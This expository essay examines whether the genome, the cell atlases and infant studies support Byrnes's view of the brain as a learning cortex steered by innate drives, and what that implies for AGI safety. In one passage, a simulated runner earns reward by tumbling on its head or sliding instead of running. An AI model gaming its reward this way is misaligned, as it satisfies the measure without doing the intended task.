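The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues in *How Emotions Are Made* (2017) that emotions such as anger and fear don't each have their own inborn circuit. Angry people may shout, cry or go quiet, and Barrett finds no single pattern in the face, body or brain that marks all cases of anger. On this theory, the brain constructs an emotion by using learned concepts, many of them from the surrounding culture, to interpret feelings from the body.

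Byrnes agrees that innate circuits need not match English words one to one, and doubts that many people think they do. He uses "an innate drive for altruism" to mean whatever circuitry leads people to find some acts of kindness rewarding, even if it matches no named emotion. Barrett's theory is a more serious problem for his argument if infants start with little more than feelings of comfort, discomfort and arousal, and culture builds the rest. There would then be few social circuits to decipher, and the claim that human drives depend on hundreds of circuits would be false for the drives that matter most. But to make a kind machine, developers would still have to find out what sort of body and upbringing turns such simple feelings into kindness, so they would need to study child development instead of the hypothalamus.

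Other critics object to describing the brain in terms of reinforcement learning. Byrnes has argued about this with the neuroscientist Eli Sennesh, and wrote a summary of their disagreement that Sennesh has not necessarily endorsed. According to the summary, Sennesh dislikes the suggestion that reward comes from the outside world, when the brain has to construct it from internal signals. He also objects to the idea that the brain maximizes a discounted sum of future rewards,

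r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is three steps away counts as 7.29.

Byrnes can give up both ideas without losing much. He already thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem compute reward inside the brain, and his worry does not depend on a particular formula for discounting. For Sennesh's benefit he is willing to call the brain a "Bellman-solving system", after the equation

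V(now) = r + V(next).

This is the prediction error formula with the error set to zero, and something still has to supply r. Even if the brain used no rewards and instead kept quantities such as temperature and blood sugar near targets, a builder would have to choose the targets. The worry disappears only if human motives have no innate source that a builder could get wrong.

Doubts about the cortex are more damaging because they affect the forecast that it will be understood first. Hawkins believes the cortex is uniform partly because its circuits look similar in different regions. He also notes that blind people use their visual cortex for other purposes, and that people can program computers although humans didn't evolve to do so. Yet he acknowledges that the mix of cells varies and that some regions have an extra cell type. In 2016, Matthew Glasser and colleagues mapped 180 distinct areas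 in each hemisphere. These areas could still all run the same learning procedure on different inputs, but if many need their own, theorists have much more to work out.

In the invented timetable given earlier, people understood the cortex in 2036 and the social instincts in 2050. If the cortex were so complicated that theorists did not understand it until 2055, two more years of engineering would put brain-like AGI in 2057, seven years after people understood the social instincts. The order would then be the reverse of the one the worry assumes.

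The cortex might also start with useful contents. On one popular view, evolution works like pretraining, in that the genome sets up a network with some knowledge built in and experience adjusts it. Some of what makes people sociable could then be in the cortex, and anyone who copied an infant's cortex in enough detail might copy that too. Byrnes replies that animals seem to have separate pathways for innate and learned reactions. In fruit flies, for example, smell signals go both to the mushroom body, which learns, and to the lateral horn, which handles innate responses. This supports his claim that there are two systems, but it doesn't show that the learning pathway starts out empty. Since a person can understand fairness without caring about it, inborn social knowledge would not guarantee good motives.

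### What evidence could settle

Researchers can estimate how much detailed wiring the genome has room to specify, and they can use cell atlases to check whether the cortex has fewer specialised cell types than the hypothalamus and brainstem. Experiments with infants, animals and artificial learners can test whether learning succeeds without innate support. If developers can reproduce a drive from a description of behavior alone, they may not need circuit maps. Comparisons between rodents and people can show how far animal research on social drives applies to people. Tests on language models can measure whether good conduct survives more reinforcement learning and longer periods of learning on the job. It is harder to test whether humanlike drives would make AGI safer, because people, who have those drives, have never been as powerful as AGI would be.

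## How much of the brain the genome can specify

One argument for a simple cortical learning algorithm is that the human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, so it must encode something shorter, and a learning procedure is an obvious candidate. Other researchers start from the same numbers but conclude that newborn animals already have a great deal of ability, which the genome encodes in compressed form.

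### The calculation

DNA is a chain of base pairs, and each position in the chain holds one of four letters. It takes two bits, or two yes-or-no choices, to pick one letter out of four. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, so it can hold at most

3.1 billion × 2 = 6.2 billion bits,

or about 775 megabytes.

To list the wiring of the cortex, we would have to name the neuron on the receiving end of every synapse. The cortex has about 16 billion neurons, and it takes about 34 bits to pick out one of them, since 2³⁴ is about 17 billion. If there are roughly 150 trillion synapses, the list needs

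150 trillion × 34 ≈ 5,100 trillion bits,

which is about 800,000 times as much as the genome can hold.

The neuron count matches the one in a blog post, SelfAwarePatterns' *Machine learning and the need for innate foundations* (2019), which gives 86 billion neurons for the whole brain, including 69 billion in the cerebellum and 16 billion in the cortex. The synapse count is rougher, at about 9,400 per neuron, close to the 10,000 in lecture slides from Stony Brook University (2020). The slides use a rounded figure of 10 billion cortical neurons and give a total of 400 terabytes, compared with about 640 from the figures above. In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) calculated 3,700 trillion bits for the whole brain, assuming 100 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each. He puts the shortfall at six orders of magnitude or more, a factor of at least a million,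 but his numbers give about 600,000.

Naming every target separately is also wasteful, because the order of a neuron's targets doesn't matter. A list that ignores order needs only about 22 bits per synapse, but it is still about 530,000 times too long for the genome. We could save more by exploiting the fact that many connections are local, but even at one bit per synapse the list would be 24,000 times too long. Other corrections make the shortfall worse, because the list leaves out how strong each connection is, and because much of the genome has nothing to do with wiring a brain. Even the lungfish genome Zador mentions, which is more than 40 times the size of ours, would be some 20,000 times too small for the 34-bit list.

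By contrast, the genome of the worm *C. elegans* has room for a full list of the worm's neural connections. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses. Naming one neuron out of 302 takes a little over 8 bits, so the list would take about 58,000 bits. The genome has about 100 million base pairs and can hold 200 million bits, over 3,000 times what the list requires. The wiring is also much the same from one worm to the next within an inbred strain. Neither fact proves that the genome specifies the wiring as a list.

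### Zador's case for innate ability

Zador argues against the belief, held by many AI researchers, that children learn quickly because the brain has a better learning algorithm than any yet invented. He considers a program that learned to answer questions about pictures from more than 10 million labelled examples. A child would have to ask a question every second, day and night, for nearly four months to collect as many answers. Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, concluded that children must learn mostly from unlabelled experience. Zador replies that many animals have far less time to learn than children do. A colt walks within hours of birth and a spider is ready to hunt from the start, so he doubts that any learning algorithm could explain these abilities.

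His best mammalian example is the burrows of deer mice. Closely related species dig tunnels of very different length and complexity. Pups fostered by mothers of another species grow up to dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

Zador also gives an evolutionary reason to expect inherited ability. Suppose one species performs at 98% of its adult level at birth, while a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month of practice to catch up. If the adults perform equally well, the first species outcompetes the second because more of its young survive the month. Learning is useful when the world changes too fast for inheritance to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it must learn where the fruit is.

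A mammal's genome can't list every connection in the brain, so Zador concludes that it must contain rules for growing the brain. Such rules can be as short as "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours", which produces a grid of any size, though a grid is much simpler than a real brain. Zador calls the limit on how much information the genome can pass between generations the genomic bottleneck. He suspects that this limit is useful because a genome with no room for the details of ancestors' lives can keep only what was repeatedly useful.

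On this view, evolution improves the genome in a slow outer loop of learning, and each individual learns in a fast inner loop within its lifetime. Training an artificial network from random settings has to do the work of both loops. A network may therefore need more examples than a child because it starts without the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, not because its learning rule is poor.

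### A small network that generates a large one

Zador and three colleagues then built a working model of the bottleneck, described in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024). In the model, a large neural network does a task, and much smaller networks, one or two for each of its layers, stand in for the genome. A small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength, or weight, of the connection between them. In the simplest experiment, each label is a string of ten 0s and 1s, so the small network receives 20 digits and returns one number. Running it on every pair of neurons fills in all the weights of a layer.

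The researchers began with a random large network and repeated a cycle, 500 times in the image experiments:

1. They trained the large network on the task for a short while.
2. They trained the small networks to reproduce the weights it had just learned.
3. They gave the large network the weights that the small networks generated, and started again.

We can write the aim as minimizing

J = E₀(G) + λH(G),

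where G is the artificial genome, E₀ is the large network's error before it has any training of its own, H is the size of the genome, and λ sets how much size counts against accuracy. In practice the researchers chose a size and reduced the error as far as they could.

| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Result before training | Ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
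| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% |
| Small colour photographs in 10 categories | About 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | About 3.3 million | 492-fold | Nearly the trained score | n/a |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated runner | 6,092 | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained score | n/a |

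Guessing gets 10% on either set of images. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, the score before training fell to that level, so the ability came from how the small networks had arranged the weights, not just from the weights' typical sizes. In BeamRider, the untrained network still played well at about 3,500-fold compression.

The inherited weights gave the photograph network a better start but did not make it learn faster. From any given score, it improved at the same rate as a network that had trained up to that score from random weights. Zador's 2019 paper proposed that innate wiring lets animals learn very rapidly, but this experiment supports only the idea that innate wiring provides a better starting point.

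The compressed weights helped with some new tasks but not others. Weights for reading digits were a slightly worse starting point than random weights for recognizing clothes. Weights for the photographs cut training on house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to about one. Copying all the original weights did no better, although it meant transferring 92 times as many numbers. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for a direct copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from random weights. The early layers seem to have contained features useful for many kinds of image, and the last layers features specific to the original ten categories.

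The simulated runner ran normally with compression, but without it often learned to move forward by tumbling on its head or sliding on its back, which earned about as much reward as running. When the researchers raised gravity by half, the compressed runner did badly at first but recovered within several hundred attempts, much sooner than a full copy of an uncompressed runner. Shuvaev and colleagues think the small genome had no room for tricks that work only in one setting.

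The best compression in these experiments is a few thousand-fold, whereas the cortex would need several hundred thousand-fold. Larger networks could in principle compress much further, because the smallest workable genome in this scheme grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. The method also passes on what the large network learned during its "lifetime", which real evolution cannot do directly. The most important limitation for the cortex is that the researchers compressed only the weights and kept the learning rule fixed. The experiments show that a small genome can encode ability, but they don't test whether it would be better for a genome to encode a good learning rule instead.

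### Later versions

Several groups have since made the model more like biology. In the original, the same genome always produces the same network, whereas real development involves chance. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a later version that stores a range of likely values for each weight and draws from it at random. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) reviews an approach by Stöckl, Lang and Maass that is closer still to what a genome might do. They evolved only the probability that a neuron of one type connects to a nearby neuron of another type, and the resulting simulated networks could do simple computations and control movement without learning.

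Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, combined inherited wiring with growth. Their network reads a stream of 0s and 1s and must report at each step, for every n from 2 to N, whether the last n digits contain an odd number of 1s. It begins with one module of neurons that solves n = 2, and each time it succeeds, it gains a copy of that module for the next n. The copies have identical internal wiring, but the links between them have to differ. With 80 neurons per module, each set of links has 6,400 weights, so ordinary training has to learn about 243,000 link weights to reach N = 40. A small network can generate the links instead, and it barely has to grow as N rises. For modules of fewer than 60 neurons, the generated links were also more robust to random disturbance.

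An animal has to behave sensibly at every age while its brain is growing, a problem the earlier work did not address. *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) investigates whether one compact generator can produce the wiring for successive stages of development.

### The same limit, read two ways

Marblestone accepts the bottleneck but draws a different conclusion. He told Patel that, if Byrnes is right, evolved knowledge lies in innate behaviors and training signals, with very little in the learning areas. The genome would then need a very compact description of the learning algorithm and the basic layout of the cortex, plus a lot of special-purpose code about spiders, friends, mothers and mates.

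On this account, the genome needs very little extra information to specify more cortex. Marblestone compares it to a language model, where the code for a network of eight layers is barely longer than the code for three. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), which relies mainly on counts of cell types, applies the idea to human evolution. Our ancestors' cortex doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's in about 6 million years because the cells that produce its neurons divided more and made more copies of the same template. An innate behavior can't grow by copying a template. Swallowing, for example, has to coordinate dozens of muscles with breathing and with what is in the mouth and stomach, and Chen and Macosko count it as one of hundreds of such patterns, each with its own inputs and timing.

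Much of what Zador says is compatible with Byrnes's view. Burrowing and a rat's fear of fox urine could both depend on the steering subsystem, as Byrnes would readily accept. The two disagree about the cortex. Zador suggests that inherited circuits in the cortical areas for faces and language provide a scaffold, which learning then fills with particular faces and a particular language. Byrnes denies that any part of the cortex is useful before it has learned.

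The bottleneck experiments show that we can't infer from the genome's small size that the cortex must learn from scratch. The digit network inherited fewer than 2,000 numbers, yet it got 94% right before any training. A genome can therefore be much too small to list a network's connections and still be big enough to generate useful ones. Byrnes's hypothesis about the cortex may be true, but it needs support other than the size of the genome.

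Byrnes gives a better argument in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, where he takes the gradual variation in the cortex's structure as a sign that the whole cortex runs versions of one algorithm with different settings. Most of the human cortex has six layers of cells and some older parts have three, with a fairly continuous range of types in between. Nobody could turn a program that sorts lists into one that solves logic puzzles in small steps and have a useful program at every step. A learning network is easy to change this way, because it will still learn as we gradually shrink some of its parts to nothing. The gradual variation is therefore evidence that researchers who understood one area would already understand much of how the others work, though it doesn't show how long the shared algorithm is.

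### What a limit on the total leaves open

The argument that the genome encodes a short learning rule and leaves plenty of room for drives has a gap at its first step, because a long learning rule would also fit in 6.2 billion bits. At 40 characters per line and 8 bits per character, the genome could hold about 19 million lines of computer code. A cortical learning algorithm that took up 1% of it would be 190,000 lines long. That is far shorter than a list of synapses, but too long for any theorist to guess.

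The drives may not need much of the genome either. Patel suggested that a reward function is "literally a line" of Python and that evolution might have produced a thousand of them. A thousand lines would take 320,000 bits, or about 0.005% of the genome. Real drives surely take more than that, since each needs senses and muscles as well as a rule. But a small cortical program does not imply a large program for drives, because the leftover space need not be filled.

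When Patel asked how many base pairs it takes to specify each part of the brain, Marblestone said he didn't know. He suggested comparing the genes that distinguish and wire up cells in the steering subsystem with the genes that distinguish one area of cortex from another. Unlike the size of the whole genome, this comparison could answer the question, but only roughly, because many genes serve every cell in the body and some of those needed to build the brain probably help build both subsystems.

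The bits that don't come from the genome can come from chance as well as experience, so the factor of 800,000 doesn't measure how much the cortex learns. If the genome only sets the odds that one type of cell connects to another, two brains with the same genes will have different wiring before either has learned anything, and a random connection takes as many bits to list as a learned one. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) proposes that such variation can be an advantage.

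If a compact rule can generate a network that reads digits, compact rules might also generate many of the hypothalamus's drive circuits from a few shared parts. Patel noticed that the reactions to spiders and to a loved one would both have to connect to the same innate visual system. Marblestone took this as a further reason to expect a long genetic program, because evolution had to wire all of this without learning. It could equally mean that each new drive needs little extra genetic information once the visual system exists. Someone would have to trace several of the circuits to find out.

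Even if the cortical rule is short, it could be hard to find. A rule of 1,000 bits would fit in 125 characters, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, strings of that length, and testing each one might require training a whole network. Zador offers "find the network that plays Go as well as possible", together with the rules of the game, as an example of a simple rule that specifies an interesting network. Carrying out that one-sentence instruction took some of the largest computations of its day.

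Shuvaev and colleagues ran into the same difficulty on a small scale. With the nine-layer photograph network, their method failed when the small networks started from random settings, because the weights those networks generated were so poor that no signal got through the large network and it could not be trained. They had to phase in the small networks while the large one learned by itself. Although a genome of fewer than 15,000 parameters was good enough for the task, they did not find it by straightforward search.

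Theorists can test their ideas in software as they go, so their search isn't random. How much testing speeds them up depends on whether a nearly correct rule works nearly as well as the right one. If it does, they can improve their guesses step by step, and the rule's shortness helps. If a partly correct rule does nothing, finding the right one may take decades, even though it would fit on a page.

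Innate drives could take longer to describe than cortical learning but be easier to discover, because researchers can find them in pieces. Chen and Macosko cite groups of cells in rodents that cause thirst, itch or nausea when stimulated, and a laboratory can find one group without knowing about the others. With enough laboratories, researchers could finish describing the drives before they finish describing cortical learning.

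## What cell atlases show about learning areas and drive areas

The time needed to describe the drives depends partly on how many groups of cells researchers have to study, and until recently nobody could count them. In 2023 several teams published lists of the cell types in the whole mouse brain. They found many more types of neuron in the hypothalamus and brainstem than in the cortex, roughly as we would expect from Byrnes's picture of the brain.

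### How researchers count cell types

Every neuron in a mouse carries the same genes but uses only some of them. To use a gene, a cell first copies it into RNA, so researchers can tell which genes are active by measuring the cell's RNA. In single-cell RNA sequencing, they break up a piece of brain, tag the RNA from each cell, and count the copies of each gene. Software then groups cells with similar counts and keeps dividing the groups until the remaining differences are too small to trust. Researchers call the smallest groups clusters and treat each one as a probable cell type.

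When researchers break up the tissue, they lose track of where each cell was. They can recover this information with MERFISH, which *Brain Spatial Genomics Atlases* (2026) explains. They give each RNA of interest its own barcode, then read the barcodes in an intact slice of brain over several rounds of fluorescent imaging.

Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, sequenced about 7 million cells from 317 mice and kept the best 4 million. They sorted these into 5,322 clusters, 5,205 of them neuronal, and grouped the clusters into 338 subclasses. Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, separately analyzed RNA from 4.4 million cell nuclei. They kept dividing each group until they could no longer find at least three genes that distinguished its parts. This produced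 4,998 clusters, 97% of them neuronal.

In *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) imaged about 10 million cells and found 5,275 of Yao's clusters. They identified the cells by matching them to Yao's list, so 5,275 is not a third independent count.

Yao and colleagues' neurons divide up as follows. Some types belong to two groups, so the columns add up to more than the total.

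| Neurons | Subclasses | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the cortex and hippocampus | 38 | 517 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the cortex, striatum, pallidum and nearby areas | 52 | 1,051 |
| Hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 73 | 1,404 |
| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and habenula | 10 | 148 |
| Excitatory, dopamine and serotonin neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain | 84 | 1,431 |
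| Inhibitory neurons of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 75 | 1,040 |

The groups don't match Byrnes's two subsystems exactly. For instance, the pallidum is in the same row as the striatum. But the other atlases agree on where cell types are most varied. Langlieb and colleagues found the most types in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and the pons and medulla in the hindbrain.

Uneven sampling doesn't explain the pattern. Yao and colleagues sequenced far more cells from the cortex and related regions than from the hypothalamus or brainstem, which should have helped them find rare cortical types. They also warn that large neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain often broke during preparation, so they may have missed some types there.

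Many neuroscientists had expected the opposite. Retina researcher Richard Masland estimated that the cortex might contain 1,000 cell types. Hongkui Zeng, a senior member of Yao's team, says in The Scientist's *A cell by cell map of the entire mouse brain* that they had assumed the rest of the brain would resemble the cortex.

The evidence from humans is more limited. Siletti and colleagues sequenced more than 3.3 million cells from over 100 places in three adult brains and sorted them into 31 "superclusters", according to the conference report *RNA regulation in brain function and disease 2022 (NeuroRNA)*. *Human brain single nucleus cell type enrichments in neurodegenerative diseases* uses a finer division of the same data, into 461 groups. We can't conclude that people have fewer cell types than mice, because the human and mouse teams stopped dividing cells into groups at different points.

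Three brains are also too few to capture differences between people. In mice, Yao and colleagues found 26 clusters that came mostly or entirely from one sex, many of them in the hypothalamus and other drive areas. The human pons samples in *A spatially-resolved transcriptional atlas of the murine dorsal pons at single-cell resolution* all came from men, so they would miss any cell type that only women have.

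### Chen and Macosko's scaling argument

Chen and Macosko, who both worked on Langlieb's atlas, used these counts to develop a general theory. They adopted Byrnes's division of the brain, with the pallidum on the steering side. They proposed that learning areas grow by repeating a standard unit, such as a small column of cortex, while steering areas grow by adding new cell types.

They describe the relation between neurons and types as a power law,

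T = aNᵇ,

where N is the number of neurons in an area, T is the number of cell types, and a and b are constants. If b is below 1, types increase more slowly than neurons. With an invented value of b = 0.2, doubling the neurons adds about 15% more types. With b = 1.2, it multiplies the types by 2.3. Chen and Macosko put b below 1 for learning areas and above 1 for steering areas, but they give no fitted values in the text, so it is hard to judge how large or how certain the difference is.

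Their explanation also doesn't quite account for the second law. If a steering area grew by adding circuits of the same average size, each with its own cell types, the number of types would increase in proportion to the number of neurons, and b would be 1. For b to exceed 1, larger areas would need more types per neuron, and it isn't obvious why they would have them. The weaker claim, that steering areas have many more types for their size, doesn't depend on the exponent.

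Chen and Macosko then apply the theory to evolution. They argue that learning areas have kept similar numbers of cell types over evolutionary time, while even an ancient region like the midbrain has continued to gain new ones. In their account, a new type is useful because it lets an animal inherit a good response to danger instead of finding it by trial and error. Yao and colleagues suggest nearly the reverse. They think the lower part of the brain, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, has many dedicated types because it handles survival. They also think these types have changed little, while the upper part, which includes the cortex, has diversified faster. Counts from adult mice can't settle this because they cover only one species at one point in its evolution.

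Chen and Macosko describe the steering subsystem as a very detailed reward function, and they suggest that AI may be hard to align partly because developers give powerful learners nothing comparable. They don't claim that a detailed reward function is always a good one. Caribou, for example, time their migration by the length of the day, but the plants they eat respond to temperature, so as the climate warms, the caribou arrive at the wrong time.

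The paper is a preprint from February 2026, and no journal version seems to have appeared. Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for the idea of the two subsystems, long discussions and help during the writing, so their agreement with him is not independent support for his theory. The cell counts are better evidence, because Byrnes was not an author of the atlases and their makers were not trying to test his ideas.

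### Two circuits up close

Chen and Macosko's example of swallowing shows how such circuits are idiosyncratic. Neurons in the medulla coordinate swallowing, and if they activate the muscles at the wrong point in a breath, food can enter the airway. Learning how these neurons avoid that would teach a researcher little about how the brain produces an itch.

Hunger is a better-understood example, largely because it matters for obesity. Two groups of neurons in the arcuate nucleus, at the base of the hypothalamus, have opposite effects on appetite. AgRP neurons become more active when an animal is short of energy, and if researchers switch them on, a well-fed mouse starts eating within minutes. POMC neurons reduce eating, but they act more slowly. Leptin, a hormone from fat cells, inhibits the AgRP neurons and excites the POMC neurons.

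Hunger depends on more than low energy. AgRP neurons also quiet down when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, before it has eaten. An engineer designing a hunger drive from common sense would probably leave this out, and researchers found it only by recording from the right cells. They could do so because the cells are easy to identify. In the atlas, Yao and colleagues found the genes *Agrp* and *Pomc* highly active in only one or a few clusters each.

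Even hunger involves more than two cell groups. Newer obesity drugs imitate a hormone called GLP-1, and Chen and Macosko report that hundreds of cell populations in the steering subsystem carry its receptor. Researchers have studied most steering populations far less than those involved in hunger. Langlieb and colleagues say that a substantial fraction of the cell types they found are largely unstudied.

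Chen and Macosko note that the two steering populations best known for dying in disease both contain pigment that makes them visible to the naked eye. These are the dopamine neurons lost in Parkinson's and the locus coeruleus, a group affected early in Alzheimer's. In an unpigmented group of a few thousand neurons, a 30% loss might be only a few hundred cells, which ordinary counting methods could miss.

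### From many cell types to a complicated reward function

Swallowing is a poor example of a reward, however. The circuit controls muscles and doesn't evaluate how good or bad a situation is, so a machine without a throat wouldn't need it. The same goes for many brainstem circuits that control breathing, posture, balance and eye movements. The atlas totals include all of their cells. A region can have many cell types without computing rewards, since the retina has dozens and computes none. Nobody has worked out what share of the types in the atlas helps compute drives.

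The hypothalamus is a fairer place to look, but it also regulates body temperature, hormones and daily rhythms. Suppose that only a tenth of the 1,404 types in the hypothalamus and extended amygdala help to compute drives. Those roughly 140 types would be enough for 28 drives if each drive needs five types of its own, and there could be many more drives if they share types. The tenth and the five are invented, but the result depends on assumptions like these, so we can't infer hundreds of drives just from thousands of cell types.

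The types may also be less distinct than the totals suggest. Chen and Macosko describe the cells of the hypothalamus and brainstem as highly discrete and bespoke. But Yao and colleagues, using similar data, found that types in these regions resemble one another more closely than types in the cortex or cerebellum do, and that types in the hypothalamus change gradually from front to back. Some hypothalamus and brainstem types could be variations on a shared design, which would make them quicker to understand as a group.

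Specifying a new cell type need not take much genetic information either. Yao and colleagues identified 534 transcription factors, genes that switch other genes on and off, whose combinations largely distinguish the cell types. There are about 25 million ways to choose three genes from 534, so a small set of genes can label thousands of types. The hard part may be specifying what each type connects to, and the atlases don't contain those instructions. NOMIS Foundation's *Scientists complete first drafts of developing mammalian brain cell atlases* (2025) announced first drafts of atlases of the developing brain, which should help researchers trace how the types arise.

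Some clusters may be the same type of cell in different conditions. For example, a neuron may use different genes when a mouse is frightened than when it is calm. Yao and colleagues partly checked for this by including over a million cells from the dark phase of the day. No cluster consisted only of dark-phase cells, so time of day was not creating many false types. Langlieb and colleagues think researchers still need data from animals facing different challenges to learn which clusters are permanent.

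The totals also depend heavily on method. Shi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial atlas of the mouse central nervous system at molecular resolution*, reported 230 types among 1.09 million cells, less than a twentieth of the number of types Yao and colleagues reported. Comparisons between regions within one atlas are safer because the same method applies to each region, but they still depend on the level of detail. When Yao and colleagues tested their classification on held-out cells, the median accuracy was 98% for subclasses and 87% for clusters. The hypothalamic group has about twice as many subclasses as the excitatory neurons of the cortex and hippocampus (73 against 38), and nearly three times as many clusters. It therefore has more types at both levels, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

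Gene activity is only indirect evidence about what a circuit computes. The Simons Foundation's *Crossing the Divide* (2022) recounts that researchers long studied the genes and functions of neurons largely separately. Verasztó, Roussel and colleagues (2026) note in *A multimodal spatial atlas of transcriptomic, morphological, and electrophysiological cell type densities* that earlier atlases did not combine gene activity with the shapes and electrical behavior of cells. Even with all three, researchers would still have to find out which neurons signal to which, and when.

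### What the counts say about the cortex

The cortex has few cell types only by comparison, and researchers keep finding more. An early sequencing study found three types of the inhibitory neurons that release a substance called somatostatin, and a later one found six. *A brief history of somatostatin interneuron taxonomy* (2024) reports that the number has since doubled or tripled from one study to the next, "to the bewilderment and some consternation of researchers in the field".

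Areas of cortex also differ from each other in their cell types. *Spatial transcriptomics in neuroscience* reports that in mice, one type of excitatory neuron from the fourth layer makes up a third of the excitatory neurons in visual cortex but is absent from the medial prefrontal cortex. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* reports regional specialization in a monkey too. The researchers sampled eight places in the neocortex but only small parts of the hypothalamus and brainstem, so we can't use their census to determine whether the cortex is more uniform than the drive areas.

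Chen and Macosko interpret such differences as different settings of a shared learning algorithm, each suited to the kind of information an area stores. This interpretation fits Byrnes's argument from the gradual variation in cortical layers. But a missing cell type could also mean that an area carries out a step of the algorithm differently or skips it. Researchers would need to know what the missing cells do before they could tell whether the settings or the algorithm itself differs.

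There is still good evidence that knowledge of one cortical area carries over to others. Yao and colleagues found that the cortex's inhibitory types are shared across its areas. They counted more clusters in a single cortical area than in many of the small, named clumps of neurons in the hypothalamus and brainstem. A researcher may therefore have fewer types to deal with in one of those clumps than in a patch of cortex, but will find mostly new types in the next clump and many of the same types in the next cortical area.

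This saves work after someone has understood the first patch of cortex, but it doesn't make the first patch easy to understand. A computer chip contains only a few kinds of transistor, and we could list them all without learning what program it is running.

Experiments suggest that a list of cell types can leave out important facts about how neurons learn. A cortical neuron might learn from a general signal that things went well or badly, or it might need a signal about its own contribution. Valerio Francioni and colleagues in Mark Harnett's laboratory at MIT tested this with a brain–computer interface, so they knew how particular neurons affected the result. They found that individual neurons receive teaching signals tailored to them (MIT, *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals*). Two neurons of the same type can therefore need different signals, and a theory of cortical learning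 has to explain how each neuron gets the right one.

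## Whether cortical learning needs innate support to become capable

Some of the signals that teach an infant's cortex may come from outside it. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Clark Barrett argued in *Resolving the debate on innate ideas* (2005) that motives and concepts evolved together. On the strongest version of this view, researchers can't understand learning and drives separately, because a cortex without innate guidance would learn nothing useful. A program running the cortical learning algorithm would then be useless until researchers had also worked out at least part of the steering subsystem.

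How long the wait would be depends on which signals are necessary and how exact they have to be. If a programmer could imitate them in an afternoon, there would be almost no wait. If the necessary signals included the social instincts, nobody could build a capable machine without first understanding how those instincts work, and Byrnes's worry would no longer apply.

### Newborns and faces

Goren, Sarty and Wu (1975), in *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants*, moved head-shaped patterns in front of 40 babies with a median age of nine minutes. The babies turned their eyes and heads more to follow a face than a scrambled face or a blank. Psychologists largely ignored the result, partly because other studies had found that one-month-old babies showed no preference for faces.

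Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, set out to explain the conflict. They describe a repeat of the experiment with 24 newborns, who were 37 minutes old on average. The experimenter moved each pattern slowly along an arc without knowing which pattern she was holding. The babies' eyes followed the face for an average of 48°, the scrambled face for 40° and the blank for 21°.

With older babies, the result depended on the task. When a still picture appeared straight ahead, five-week-olds looked about equally long at faces and scrambled faces, while ten-week-olds looked longest at the face. Morton and Johnson's team then put babies in a slowly rotating chair, so they had to keep turning to see the picture. This time only the five-week-olds followed the face farther. When the researchers divided this group by age, babies of 23 to 30 days showed the effect but those of 34 to 43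 days did not.

A single ability that improves with age can't explain both results, so Morton and Johnson proposed two mechanisms. CONSPEC, which is present at birth, turns the baby toward anything laid out roughly like a face. CONLERN learns what faces look like from what the baby then sees, and starts to affect where the baby looks at about two months of age. Byrnes cites this work as evidence that the human brainstem forces attention onto faces.

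CONSPEC could be very crude. Morton and Johnson suggest that three dark blobs in the positions of two eyes and a mouth might be enough to trigger it. They also found that newborns turned toward a checkerboard designed to suit their eyesight much more than toward the face. A detector this crude can still be useful to a baby, because few other things in a nursery have the layout of a face. But the arrangement of the features does seem to matter. In an experiment by Kleiner, newborns looked at a face 69% of the time when the alternative was a pattern with the same amount of contrast at each level of detail but a different arrangement.

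It is less certain that the detector is in the brainstem. *Fast Detector/First Responder*, a review, argues that structures below the cortex very likely control where newborns look, because the cortex is still immature. But Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, point out that neurons in the monkey's superior colliculus respond equally to upright and upside-down face patterns. Electrical recordings from babies one to four days old suggest that part of their response to faces comes from the cortex, although the cortex could be relaying a signal from below. The evidence from chicks is stronger. Kobylkov and Vallortigara recorded neurons that preferred an upright face pattern in young chicks that had never seen a face, so at least one kind of brain can have such a detector without learning it.

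These experiments measured where babies look. They don't tell us what a baby would fail to learn without the pull toward faces.

### Monkeys raised without faces

In *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, Sugita (2008) reported that infant monkeys kept from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months still preferred photographs of faces and could tell one face from another. After a month of seeing only human faces or only monkey faces, they could easily distinguish faces of the kind they had seen but had trouble with the other kind.

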